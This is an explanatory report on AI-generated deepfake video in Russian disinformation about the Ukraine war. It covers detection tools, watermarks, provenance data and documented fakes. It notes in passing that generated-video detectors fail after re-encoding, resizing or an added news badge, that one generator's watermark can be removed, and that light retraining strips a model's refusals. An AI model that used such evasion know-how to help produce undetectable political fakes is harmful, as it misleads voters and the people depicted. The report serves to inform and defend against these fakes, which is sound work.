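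That free model, LTX 2.3, took about three minutes per clip on a single data-centre graphics processor, while two others took 12 and 33 minutes. An early face swap took several days, though its maker could then reuse the trained model for any number of videos of the same two people. A maker who needs one video of one person now saves nearly all of that time, along with the work of collecting and preparing pictures.

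Making a fake also takes much less skill now, because the user only has to describe the scene. Commercial services block many requests to depict real politicians, but free models run on one consumer graphics card, as Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *CivicBench*. Their users need no account, and the developer keeps no record of what they make. Zhang and colleagues add that users can weaken or remove a model's built-in refusals with fairly light retraining.

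### How detectors work

The simplest way to detect a fake video is to look for visible errors, such as a blurred edge where the face meets the hair, misshapen teeth, shadows that fall the wrong way or lips that lag behind the sound. An early detector checked for unnatural blinking. These checks get less useful with each generation of software, because developers try to remove the errors that viewers notice.

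Other traces are statistical. Generators build large pictures from smaller ones, which can leave regular patterns that photographs don't normally contain. A real camera leaves a faint pattern of sensor noise that a generated video lacks. Blood flow changes skin colour slightly with each heartbeat, so some detectors try to measure a pulse. Gazis and colleagues advise using the pulse only as supporting evidence, because compression, make-up or poor light can hide it in a genuine video. Most detectors are neural networks that learn such differences from thousands of labelled examples, and developers often can't say which differences their detectors rely on.

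Software and people notice different things. The LTX clips that fooled viewers most often in *DF26* were among the easier ones for several detectors.

Comparing a fake with the original footage gives stronger evidence than any of these traces. If an investigator finds the video that a lip-synced fake was made from, the two will match frame by frame except around the mouth. Investigators can check a face swapped on to existing footage in the same way. A scene generated from text has no original footage, although its maker may have started from a photograph that someone can find.

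### Watermarks and provenance data

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to the pixels or sound as it creates them. People can't see or hear the pattern, but matching software can detect it. Because the pattern is part of the picture or sound, it remains when someone copies the video without its accompanying data, though cropping and compression can weaken it.

Provenance data is a signed record attached to a file. A camera or editing program computes a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It adds details such as the time, the device and any edits, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Each later edit can add an entry, which builds a history of the file. The best-known version is Content Credentials, a standard from C2PA, a coalition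 of technology and media companies.

Watermarks and provenance data both depend on cooperation. Large commercial services mark their videos, but a propagandist can use a free generator that doesn't. Cakiroglu and colleagues mention one free image generator whose watermark anyone can remove by editing a single line of code. Provenance data is lost if a platform strips it out or someone films the screen. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a video is real, and labels on some AI content may lead people to trust whatever has no label.

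A valid signature also doesn't prove that a video is true, since a camera will sign footage of an actor playing a whistleblower. Provenance data is more useful for confirming that material is genuine. If a broadcaster signed everything it published, a clip with its logo but no signature would look suspicious, provided platforms kept the signatures.

### Tests on political video

A detector gives each video a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the user. Researchers often summarise performance as the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

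Leading detectors reached AUCs above 0.95 on older tests, which mostly used face swaps and other edited faces. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that open-source detectors' AUCs fell by 45–50% when researchers tested them on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, and that no commercial tool reached 90% accuracy.

*CivicBench*, from November 2026, is the most recent test of detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues used eight free generators to make 10,800 clips of invented politicians in scenes such as speeches, briefings and debates. They compared these with 2,632 real clips from sources including the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Published detectors that had not been trained on political video had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.78. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the best detector caught 39% of the fakes.

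In practice, users can't set the threshold to give exactly 5% false alarms, because they don't know in advance which videos are real. When Cakiroglu and colleagues kept the thresholds from training, which were also meant to give 5% false alarms, published detectors wrongly flagged 11–15% of the real political clips. The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, did much better, with an AUC of 0.94. It caught 78% of the fakes at 5% false alarms, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of real clips at its original threshold. But its AUC was only 0.72 on official statements from *DF26*, so its lead on *CivicBench* may not carry over to other fakes. The researchers also found that deliberate changes to a video's pixels, too small for most viewers to notice, can hide fakes from most published detectors or make some of those detectors flag real footage.

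*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection tools on videos and images that had circulated on social media, mainly about American politics. About 82% of the 173 videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate than using the best of the three commercial video tools, which was right 77% of the time. Commercial tools did better on still images, where the best was right 94% of the time.

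A detector's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold, the score at which it labels a video fake. Hive Moderation, a commercial tool, was right about only 45% of the videos, but its AUC of 0.78 shows that its scores separated real from fake fairly well and that its threshold was badly set. An expert with enough known examples could correct the threshold, but an ordinary user who sees only "real" or "fake" could not. Several companies advertise more than 98% accuracy, while four of the tools Lin and colleagues tested were right less than 65% of the time.

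### Unfamiliar generators

Detectors do worst on fakes made with software they were not trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of face swaps and similar edits. One had an AUC of 0.94 on a recent set of edited faces but 0.50 on the *DF26* clips, which is no better than guessing. The best of the nine reached 0.70 on those clips. Another scored 0.93 on clips from one version of the generator Wan 2.2 but was close to guessing on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5.

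Training detectors on newer fakes can help, though unpredictably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from HunyuanVideo, its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, without any Veo clips in the training data. The detector's score on another generator, Kling 3.0, hardly changed. Retraining on LTX clips instead made the detector slightly worse on average.

Miyachi and Uys, whose company BitMind sells a detector, argue that developers should retrain continually. Successive versions of their product improved from 0.86 to 0.94 on videos from generators that the oldest version was not trained on. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Shykula and colleagues' results also support it. Even a developer who retrains every week will be behind a propagandist who uses a model released since the last update.

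### Compression and re-recording

Social media platforms compress videos, which removes the fine detail that many detectors rely on. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression cut the best face-based detectors' AUC scores, which measure how well they separate real videos from fake ones, by 25–40 percentage points on one set of videos.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated how a video changes as people share it. They gave nine video generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and had them generate the rest. AI models trained specifically to detect generated video caught 46% of the fakes in clean copies and 30% after one round of re-encoding. When the researchers also halved the picture's dimensions, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge, the models caught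 1.4% of the fakes and classified almost every video, real or fake, as real.

Adding the badge alone to re-encoded videos cut the share of fakes caught from 30% to 14%, although the scene underneath was the same. Russian operations already put broadcasters' logos on their videos to impress viewers, and the logos may also help the videos evade detection software.

One of these models, Skyra, owed much of its success to the time labels on clips. It was far more likely to flag clips that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, probably because many fakes in its training data did. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time labels with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its average accuracy on real and fake videos fell from about 70% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A detector can therefore score well on a test by relying on something unrelated to whether a video is fake.

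Lin and colleagues found that further blurring or compression made little difference to most detectors. But their videos came from social media and had already lost much of their detail.

Liang and colleagues did not test re-recording, in which someone plays a fake on a screen and films it. Re-recording probably harms detection at least as much as compression does, because it removes provenance data, blurs the generator's traces and adds the sensor noise of a real camera.

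### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if fakes are rare. Take one that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, which is better than any detector managed in *CivicBench*. A platform runs it on 10,000 videos, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector catches 90 of the fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real videos, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%:

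0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

How often an alarm is right depends on how common fakes are. If the same detector checks a folder of suspicious clips, half of which are fake, about 95% of its alarms are right. A fact-checker who examines videos that readers have reported can therefore trust an alarm much more than a platform that scans every upload can.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. Miyachi and Uys's detector caught only 24% of the deepfakes from 2024 when they allowed it to flag 1% of real videos. Among the platform's 10,000 videos, it would catch 24 fakes, miss 76 and wrongly flag 99 real videos.

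Another option is to check each video with a second detector. If two detectors like the one in the example made their mistakes independently, about 77% of the videos that both flagged would be fake. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

The software is still useful for deciding which videos to check first. In the original example, a flagged video is about 15 times as likely to be fake as an average one, and only ten fakes remain among the 9,415 videos the detector doesn't flag. But a flag on its own is weak evidence, and a false one can do harm, because people embarrassed by a genuine video can use it to claim that the video is fake.

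Investigators therefore combine detection software with tracing a video's origin. They look for the earliest copy and for any footage it may have been made from. They also check whether the supposed speaker or broadcaster published it, and which accounts posted it first. Compression doesn't weaken this evidence, which can also expose genuine clips with false captions. If a report with the BBC's logo appears nowhere in the BBC's output and first surfaced on a week-old account, it is probably fake, even if the software rates it unlikely to be. Tracing takes much longer than running a detector, though, and a fake may have reached most of its audience before anyone finishes.

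## Which fakes about the war have been documented, and how many used AI?

Journalists, fact-checkers and officials have exposed many fakes about the war, but nobody has a complete list, and few counts separate AI fakes from those made by older methods. A fake's language, platform and subject usually suggest its intended audience, but many fakes spread well beyond that audience, and some seem to have been aimed at several.

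Many of the exposures come from Ukrainian state bodies, including the army's news site ArmyInform, the state news agency Ukrinform and the National Security and Defense Council's Center for Countering Disinformation. Because Ukraine is at war with Russia, all of them have reason to publicise Russian fakes and to make them sound coordinated. This matters mainly when they give totals or describe a plan behind the videos, since other people can check whether a particular video is false.

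### Fakes aimed at Ukrainians

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion, hackers posted a deepfake on the website of the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24. In it, Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was poor, with a head that looked too large for the body and a voice that was too deep. The Ukrainian government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video to deny it. Facebook and YouTube removed copies. The fake probably owed its credibility more to appearing on a real broadcaster's website than to the AI.

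The video was unusual for its time. *Disinformation about Ukraine in Europe 2024-2025*, by the Ukrainian research and fact-checking group VoxUkraine, describes Russia's use of AI in 2022 as minimal and mostly limited to fakes aimed at Ukrainians. Deepfakes aimed at foreign audiences became more common from 2023.

Later fakes often show ordinary soldiers. An invented soldier is a safer subject than a president because nobody can come forward to deny the video. In November 2025, as Russian troops closed in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in the Donetsk region, the news agency AFP found dozens of AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers handing over their weapons or weeping on the way to the front. The videos had drawn millions of views in total, according to AFP's article *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*, published by Prothom Alo. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods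 social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that the videos ran on TikTok, Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, and that visual glitches showed they were fake.

These videos were also meant for viewers outside Ukraine. The Center for Countering Disinformation had warned on 5 November about TikTok clips of a "mass surrender" near Pokrovsk, most of which had captions in several foreign languages, according to Kohanets in *Deepfake Blitz*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025) cites a Russian military blogger who accused Russian state media of using AI to fake Ukrainian surrenders.

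The fake videos of frightened soldiers in Ward's article use the faces of real Russians without their permission, so anyone who recognises a face can expose the video without any software.

In February 2026 an unnamed soldier in a TikTok video described a unit abandoned in a swamp. ArmyInform's *A unit in a swamp, a soldier without a name* (2026) points out that he never blinked and that his lips did not match his words. The account would have been suspicious even if the video had been flawless, because it was new and had no connection to anyone in the army.

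The most-viewed fake soldier appeared in a Facebook video of 7 May 2026 that drew more than 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press. The analysis company LetsData calls such characters "synthetic authoritative figures", meaning invented members of a trusted group, whose statements carry more weight than anonymous posts.

Other videos show invented civilians. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos* describes AI-made street interviews in which supposed passers-by call the war senseless and accuse the government of blocking peace. The Center for Countering Disinformation said detection tools had confirmed that the interviews were fake. Such tools are often wrong, so the stronger evidence is that the clips share a visual style and everyone in them gives a gloomy answer.

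Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported a much larger figure. In April 2026 the Center for Countering Disinformation publicised Sensity's finding of more than 1,000 synthetic videos, which together formed a "narrative kill chain". Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* describes this as a modular system with different messages for different groups, such as the futility of resistance for soldiers. Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* names civilians and Western audiences as the other targets.

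Sensity's count is good evidence that AI fakes about the war now exist in large numbers. It is weaker evidence for McManus's argument, because a total of 1,000 doesn't show how many of the videos were meant for Western viewers or how many people watched them. The total may also count the same clip several times with different captions. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and it implies that someone planned the whole set, but a thousand videos on similar themes could equally come from many people copying what worked.

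In August 2026 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and sells monitoring of false claims, reported deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated the clips, which had about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That is about a seventh of the audience for the Facebook soldier. Since the viewers were following pro-Kremlin channels, many may have been Russians, or Ukrainians who already sympathised with Russia.

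Makers of fakes also exploit events in Ukrainian politics. In the summer of 2026 Zelensky dismissed the popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, which set off street protests. A video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian then described a Reuters article about an alleged plot by Zelensky to assassinate Fedorov. Fornusek (2026) points out in *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* that Reuters had published no such article. Someone could have made the video with AI or ordinary editing software.

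### Fakes aimed at Western publics

Alan Read is a professor of theatre at King's College London with no connection to politics. An obscure account tagged him in a video in which he seemed to attack Emmanuel Macron and say that Western leaders were aboard a *Titanic* named "European Union". The makers had added a cloned voice to a genuine clip of Read that King's had posted. Mosolova reported the case for BBC Monitoring on 27 February 2026 in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*. The fake was easy to prove because Read could deny it and the original clip was public.

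Mosolova gives no view count for the Read video, but some other videos in the same wave had hundreds of thousands of views. Another set of videos, which showed young Polish women calling for Poland to leave the EU, went viral on TikTok in late December 2025. A Polish government spokesman pointed to Russian syntax in the women's speech, and TikTok removed the videos and the accounts that posted them.

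The Read video and the Polish ones fit a broader effort to weaken the EU and are not mainly about Ukraine. Weakening the EU might reduce aid to Ukraine in the long run, but these videos contain no argument against aid. Other videos in the wave accused the Ukrainian government of corruption while it was asking its partners for money.

#### Zelensky's drugs, hotels and mansions

Stories about Zelensky's supposed wealth and vices target aid more directly, since few taxpayers want to pay for a president's villa. Corruption in Ukraine is a real problem, which makes the inventions easier to believe. Most of the well-documented ones did not need AI:

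- In 2023 the Doppelgänger operation copied French and German government websites and set up at least five sites with typical French names. VoxUkraine found that these sites spread claims of Zelensky's drug addiction, and even short cartoons about it.
- In November 2024 pro-Russian accounts claimed that Zelensky had bought a hotel in the French ski resort of Courchevel. Their proof was a copy of the hotel's website with a company added that supposedly belonged to Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska. The genuine site mentioned no such company, and the hotel had French owners.
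- In March 2025 a site called Clear Story News published a letter in which Zelensky's office seemed to ask for a plan to damage Donald Trump's image. The site claimed that Zelensky was paying Western journalists with American taxpayers' money. Someone had digitally altered the seal and signature, and the layout did not match the office's real letters, according to NewsGuard's analysis in The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025).

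In November 2026 a genuine video of expensive cars circulated with the false claim that Hennadii Vatsak, a lawmaker from Zelensky's party, had posted it to motivate Ukrainians to fight. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that Vatsak does not represent the party and that the video contains no call to fight. Lead Stories does not attribute the false claim to Russia, and someone with no connection to Moscow might have made it.

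Some attacks on Ukrainian leaders have used AI. In 2024 a viral video put Zelensky's face on a man performing an Eastern dance, with captions such as "This man is sending Ukrainians to die". VoxUkraine also describes a fake excerpt from an interview that the former foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba gave to France 24. It uses a cloned voice to make Kuleba appear to complain that gradual sanctions hurt Europe's economy most.

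The Turkish site Aydinlik published a more elaborate deepfake showing two of Zelensky's most senior officials, Andriy Yermak and army commander Oleksandr Syrskyi, discussing bribing US senator Lindsey Graham to obtain weapons. Detection tools put the probability that it was fake at between 89.9% and 99.9%. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* also provided better proof by tracing some of the footage to reports that Syrskyi had recorded a year earlier, with different audio.

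Mosolova cites researchers at Clemson University, who found that each time Storm-1516 launched a false story accusing Zelensky of corruption, the story made up roughly 7.5% of all discussion of him on X in the following week. That is a large share for an invented story, although it presumably includes posts mocking or debunking it.

#### Refugees

Fake stories about refugees have an obvious audience in Poland and Germany, which have taken in many Ukrainians. VoxUkraine lists a false report that Ukrainians beat up Poles for refusing to say "Glory to Ukraine" and another that Berlin was deporting more than a million Ukrainians. Such fakes have used AI since at least September 2023, when the Matryoshka operation began spreading deepfakes that portrayed refugees as greedy and ungrateful.

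The EEAS's *Same-sex Marriages as an “EU Membership Requirement”* (2026) gives two examples of fake videos from the winter of 2025–26. One used the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that a Ukrainian refugee who worked at a mortuary in Toulouse had hidden drugs in graves. Its makers had combined photographs from different years, all available online. The other used the Euronews logo and claimed that Germany, Spain and France would stop paying pensions because of the cost of refugees. The real Euronews report was about ageing populations and did not mention Ukraine.

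Both stories seem designed for Western Europeans, and the *Le Point* video had English captions. But the monitors found one on a Telegram channel in the Kharkiv region and the other on a channel in occupied Zaporizhzhia. They were watching channels in Ukraine, so they could not easily have found the fakes elsewhere. A story about hostile or criminal refugees can also be used to persuade Ukrainians that Europe does not want them.

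#### Borrowed logos

NewsGuard has made the most systematic count of fakes that imitate news organisations. Between March 2023 and September 2026, it found 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). Euronews was imitated most often, with 82 fakes. The makers copy an outlet's logo and graphics but only sometimes clone a reporter's voice, so the method with the most documented fakes does not require AI.

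NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* puts the increase over the past year at 850%. Part of the rise could come from a more thorough search, as with the doubling Ward reports. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells companies a service that monitors misinformation about their brands.

Other fakes imitate the work of researchers. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda fabricates fake story about mass desertions in Ukrainian army* reports that Russian media spread one such video after Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025. The video carried the Institute for the Study of War's logo and an invented quotation from the American commentator William Kristol, and it claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had begun to surrender en masse.

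#### Losses, officers and elections

In 2025 pro-Kremlin sources claimed that hackers had obtained secret data on Ukrainian casualties. The invented figures supported the claim that Ukraine is running out of soldiers, which is one of the most direct arguments against sending it weapons. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) links the hacking claim to a wider effort to present Ukraine's defeat as inevitable and Western support as useless. Ukraine seldom publishes its losses, so readers had little to compare the figures with. The most recent official figure was 46,000 dead, which Zelensky had given in August 2025.

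Fakes with poor AI images can also spread widely. In August 2025 a story spread that Russian forces had captured three British officers in a raid on a Ukrainian naval base. DW, the German broadcaster, compared the story's AI images to cheap cartoons, and nothing suggested that the officers existed. Two former British MPs shared the story, which spread as far as Norway and Pakistan. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims It Caught Two UK Officers in Ukraine* reports that one website cropped out the officers' badly drawn passports after a defence publication noticed them, and that the Russian state news agency TASS ran the story anyway.

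Recent fakes also target politicians who might decide on future aid. Ahead of the next French presidential election, Moscow-linked campaigns falsely claimed that the centre-left politician Raphaël Glucksmann had helped to set up torture prisons in Ukraine. *Fact check* (Fornusek, 2026) reports that Viginum, the French agency that counters foreign interference, has detected hundreds of disinformation operations around the vote.

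#### An ordinary fortnight

Daily logs are a useful addition to a list of famous cases because they include fakes that attract little attention. Detector Media (2026), a Ukrainian media watchdog, recorded 13 disinformation campaigns between 12 and 18 August 2026. The examples in its summary are claims of Ukrainian crime and sabotage in Poland, images of Warsaw taxi signs banning the Ukrainian language, an invented attack by Zelensky's daughter on a London waiter, and a false BBC report about a stolen pendant. Of these examples, Detector Media identifies only the taxi signs as AI-generated.

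The week before, Detector Media (2026) had recorded 11 false narratives. Propagandists presented a scientific study of population trends as a plot to reduce the population, forged items from European media and falsely described a former Swedish member of parliament as a "British mercenary". In another case, Russian media reported as fact that Britain would release prisoners early to fight for Ukraine. According to Detector Media, the source was a satirical post by the former British diplomat Ian Proud.

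### Fakes for several audiences: towns that Russia had not taken

Militarnyi's *Fake Kupiansk* reports that in December 2025 Russian troops filmed themselves in a village behind their own lines and presented it as the city of Kupiansk. By spring 2026, some Russian sources were using AI to make false claims of conquest.

The Institute for the Study of War warned on 11 May 2026 that it was seeing more AI-generated footage of Russian flags going up along the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Turns to AI-Made Victory Videos as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall*. One clip appeared to show soldiers of Ukraine's 81st Airmobile Brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village of Piskunivka. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* notes that the institute linked the trend to Russia's slowing advance.

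Some of these videos mix real and invented material. The Center for Countering Disinformation describes small groups of Russian soldiers who slip through the Ukrainian lines, plant a flag in a village, film it and leave without holding the village. An editor then adds AI-generated elements to make the raid look like a large offensive, according to UNN's *Russian propaganda uses AI to create fake videos of "flag-raisings"*.

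The best-explained case is from July 2026. A Russian Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers posted a video of a soldier with a flag at Bilyi Kolodiaz, in the Kharkiv region, and announced its "liberation". GeoConfirmed, a group that works out where war footage was filmed, matched the landscape to Bilyi Kolodiaz, so the drone footage was probably genuine. However, the soldier and then the flag disappeared from the picture for no reason. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that another researcher compared the video with a satellite image and calculated that the soldier was three metres wide. A week later, the Russian Defence Ministry claimed the settlement, while Ukraine's General Staff put the Russian forces about ten kilometres away.

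Bern counted 35 videos from June to August 2026 that AI had probably generated or altered. Detection software was confident about only ten of them. The other 25 are not necessarily genuine, but the use of AI in them is a judgement rather than a finding. Analysts can test the territorial claims more easily by comparing them with other evidence of where the troops are.

The same approach works for fakes that use little or no AI. On 5 September 2026 a Russian source published old and doctored footage to support Putin's claim that Russia had taken Svyatohirsk. The Institute for the Study of War's last evidence had put the nearest Russian troops 13 kilometres from the town, according to its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7, 2026* (2026).

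On 9 November 2026 the Financial Times described a video from Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region whose capture Putin had announced in October. In the video, a soldier waves a Russian flag from the window of a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, who leads the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source investigation group, noticed that the flag suddenly seems to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge, which he thought compression could not explain. Ukrainian troops still held their lines in the town nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

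Such videos could persuade Ukrainians to give up, Russians to support the war and Western governments to press Ukraine into concessions. Daniel Mealie of the Institute for the Study of War considers them part of a campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. But their makers may also have aimed them at their own superiors. Mealie thinks individual combat units made the videos on their own initiative, and the Financial Times' sources describe commanders who invent conquests because Putin demands progress.

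Other evidence supports this explanation. In June, flag videos appeared near Kostiantynivka. A Ukrainian general said in RBC-Ukraine that Russian commanders had already reported capturing the city and were now looking for proof. In July, a Russian pro-war channel similarly said that a commander had hidden losses of territory by sending flag videos to his superiors. According to the channel, they discovered the deception when they noticed that a soldier's legs did not touch the ground.

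Influencing Western opinion is at most a secondary purpose of some of these fakes, but they can still affect it, particularly after the Defence Ministry reposts them. The practice continues. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that a clip of 15 November 2026 credited Russia's 3rd Army Corps with an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, and that the Institute for the Study of War considered the clip AI-doctored.

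Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine. After claiming on 3 July 2026 to have captured Kostiantynivka, the Russian Defence Ministry dismissed a video of Ukrainian soldiers raising their flag there as AI-generated. *Минобороны раскрыло фейк о поднятии флага Украины в Константиновке* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, lists the ministry's reasons: a figure in a window moves unnaturally, the soldiers do not open their mouths while speaking, their uniforms are too clean, and the picture quality is low. Analysts cite much the same signs when they argue that Russian videos are fake. An outsider cannot tell whether the flag video is genuine without the original file or independent evidence of who was in the town.

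### AI and conventional fakes compared

In the table, "conventional" covers forged documents, copied websites, false captions and ordinary editing. "Unclear" means the evidence does not show whether the makers used AI.

| Date | Fake | Main audience | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | Zelensky tells troops to surrender | Ukrainians | AI |
| Feb 2026 | Abandoned soldier on TikTok | Ukrainians | AI |
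| May 2026 | Soldier on Facebook | Ukrainians | AI |
| Aug 2026 | Two lawmakers call for surrender | Ukrainians | AI |
| Aug 2026 | Signs in Warsaw taxis | Ukrainians | AI |
| Aug 2026 | Unian video about an assassination plot | Ukrainians | Unclear |
| 2023 | Zelensky's drug addiction | Western | Conventional |
| 2024 | Zelensky dancing | Western | AI |
| 2024–25 | Kuleba on sanctions | Western | AI |
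| Nov 2024 | Hotel in Courchevel | Western | Conventional |
| Mar 2025 | Letter about Trump's image | Western | Conventional |
| 2025 | "Hacked" casualty data | Western | Conventional |
| Aug 2025 | Captured British officers | Western | AI |
| Dec 2025 | Polish women call for EU exit | Western | AI |
| Winter 2025–26 | Refugee hides drugs in graves | Western | Conventional |
| Winter 2025–26 | Refugees end pension payments | Western | Unclear |
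| Feb 2026 | Alan Read attacks Macron | Western | AI |
| Oct 2026 | Glucksmann and torture prisons | Western | Unclear |
| Nov 2026 | Vatsak's luxury cars | Western | Conventional |
| Undated | Yermak and Syrskyi discuss a bribe | Western | AI |
| Nov 2025 | Soldiers surrender near Pokrovsk | Several | AI |
| Dec 2025 | Village presented as Kupiansk | Several | Conventional |
| Jun–Aug 2026 | 35 videos of supposed advances | Several | Probably AI |
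| Sep 2026 | Capture of Svyatohirsk | Several | Unclear |
| Oct 2026 | Flag in Dobropillya | Several | AI |
| Nov 2026 | Strike in Druzhkivka | Several | AI |

AI was certainly or probably involved in 15 of the 26 entries, but that share doesn't measure how common AI is in fakes about the war. Deepfakes attract more coverage than forged letters, so they are easier to find, and one entry can cover a single video or dozens. The EEAS's figure of 27% of incidents in 2025 is a better guide, though its scope is broader.

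Most of the fakes aimed at Ukrainians and most of the false reports from the front used AI, while those aimed at Western audiences divide almost evenly between AI and conventional fakes. All six conventional fakes for Western audiences attack Ukraine's leaders, its refugees or its chances in the war, which are the subjects most likely to affect support for aid. Two of the six Western AI fakes, the Read and Polish videos, are mainly about the EU. McManus is right that Russia's supporters use deepfakes and that some of these deepfakes target the West, but the headline on Ward's article makes AI seem more central to the campaign against Western aid than these cases suggest.

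## Who makes and spreads the fakes, and how is that established?

Researchers trace many of the best-documented fakes to three operations: Storm-1516, Doppelgänger and Matryoshka. The names label patterns of activity, and researchers don't always agree on where one operation ends and another begins. The American security company Recorded Future (2025) treats CopyCop as another name for Storm-1516, while NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* uses it only for the websites and accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories. United24 Media's *Fake News Flooding Europe* describes Storm-1516's strategy as "Matryoshka". Anyone who adds up different researchers' totals may therefore count the same fake twice.

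### Storm-1516

Storm-1516's operators may forge documents, generate a witness with AI and set up a website for a single invented scandal. *Storm-1516*, from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes a deepfake about Marcus Faber, the head of the German parliament's defence committee and a firm supporter of Ukraine. In it, a former adviser from Faber's office seemed to say that Faber was a Russian agent, and pro-Russian influencers in Germany shared it. Viginum, the French agency, attributes to Storm-1516 at least 205 operations in France and other European countries since August 2023, according to InternetUA's *У Франції зафіксували першу російську дезінформаційну атаку на президентські вибори 2027 року* (2026).

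The best-known person in the operation is John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and runs about 300 websites. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an article for the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, traces Dougan's dealings with Yuri Khoroshenky, an officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In May 2022 Khoroshenky asked Dougan to promote two channels that carried an old conspiracy theory about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan did so immediately.

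Khoroshenky worked under cover as a deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that belongs to the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin. In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, written for the German newsroom Correctiv, Hock (2026) reports that the centre financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. The leaked messages support the US Treasury's 2024 accusation that the centre "directs and subsidizes the creation and publication of deepfakes".

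The payments are weaker evidence about the operation as it is now. Viginum's count starts in August 2023, so many of them probably came before Storm-1516 existed in its present form. By 2026 Dougan was short of money and largely forgotten, according to Lyndell, while Storm-1516 was becoming more prolific, so other people must be doing much of the work. NewsGuard connects the operation with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human-rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin also owned the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg "troll farm" whose employees posed as ordinary people online. The troll farm closed in July 2023, a month before Viginum's count starts. That fits reports that Storm-1516 grew out of it, although the dates alone don't show that anyone moved from one to the other.

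### How a story about a yacht reached an American senator

In late November 2023 the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda published a story about a yacht that supposedly belonged to Zelensky. It cited documents from a "Mediterranean Association of Yacht Brokers". An English version appeared on DC Weekly, one of Dougan's sites. The site's name suggests a Washington newspaper, so American readers who would have ignored a Russian tabloid could share a link to what looked like an American newspaper.

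Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, reposted the story on X. In December, JD Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast why Americans should lose their Social Security benefits "so that one of Zelensky's ministers can buy a bigger yacht". *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), a separate investigation for The Insider, presents her repost and Vance's question as successes for the fake.

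Greene's link to the story is clear because her repost is public. Vance's link is less clear, since he spoke of a minister, not Zelensky, and may have picked up the general idea of Ukrainian officials with yachts without ever seeing DC Weekly. But the story's makers did not need him to read it, because once enough people were talking about yachts, a politician who opposed aid had a vivid example to use.

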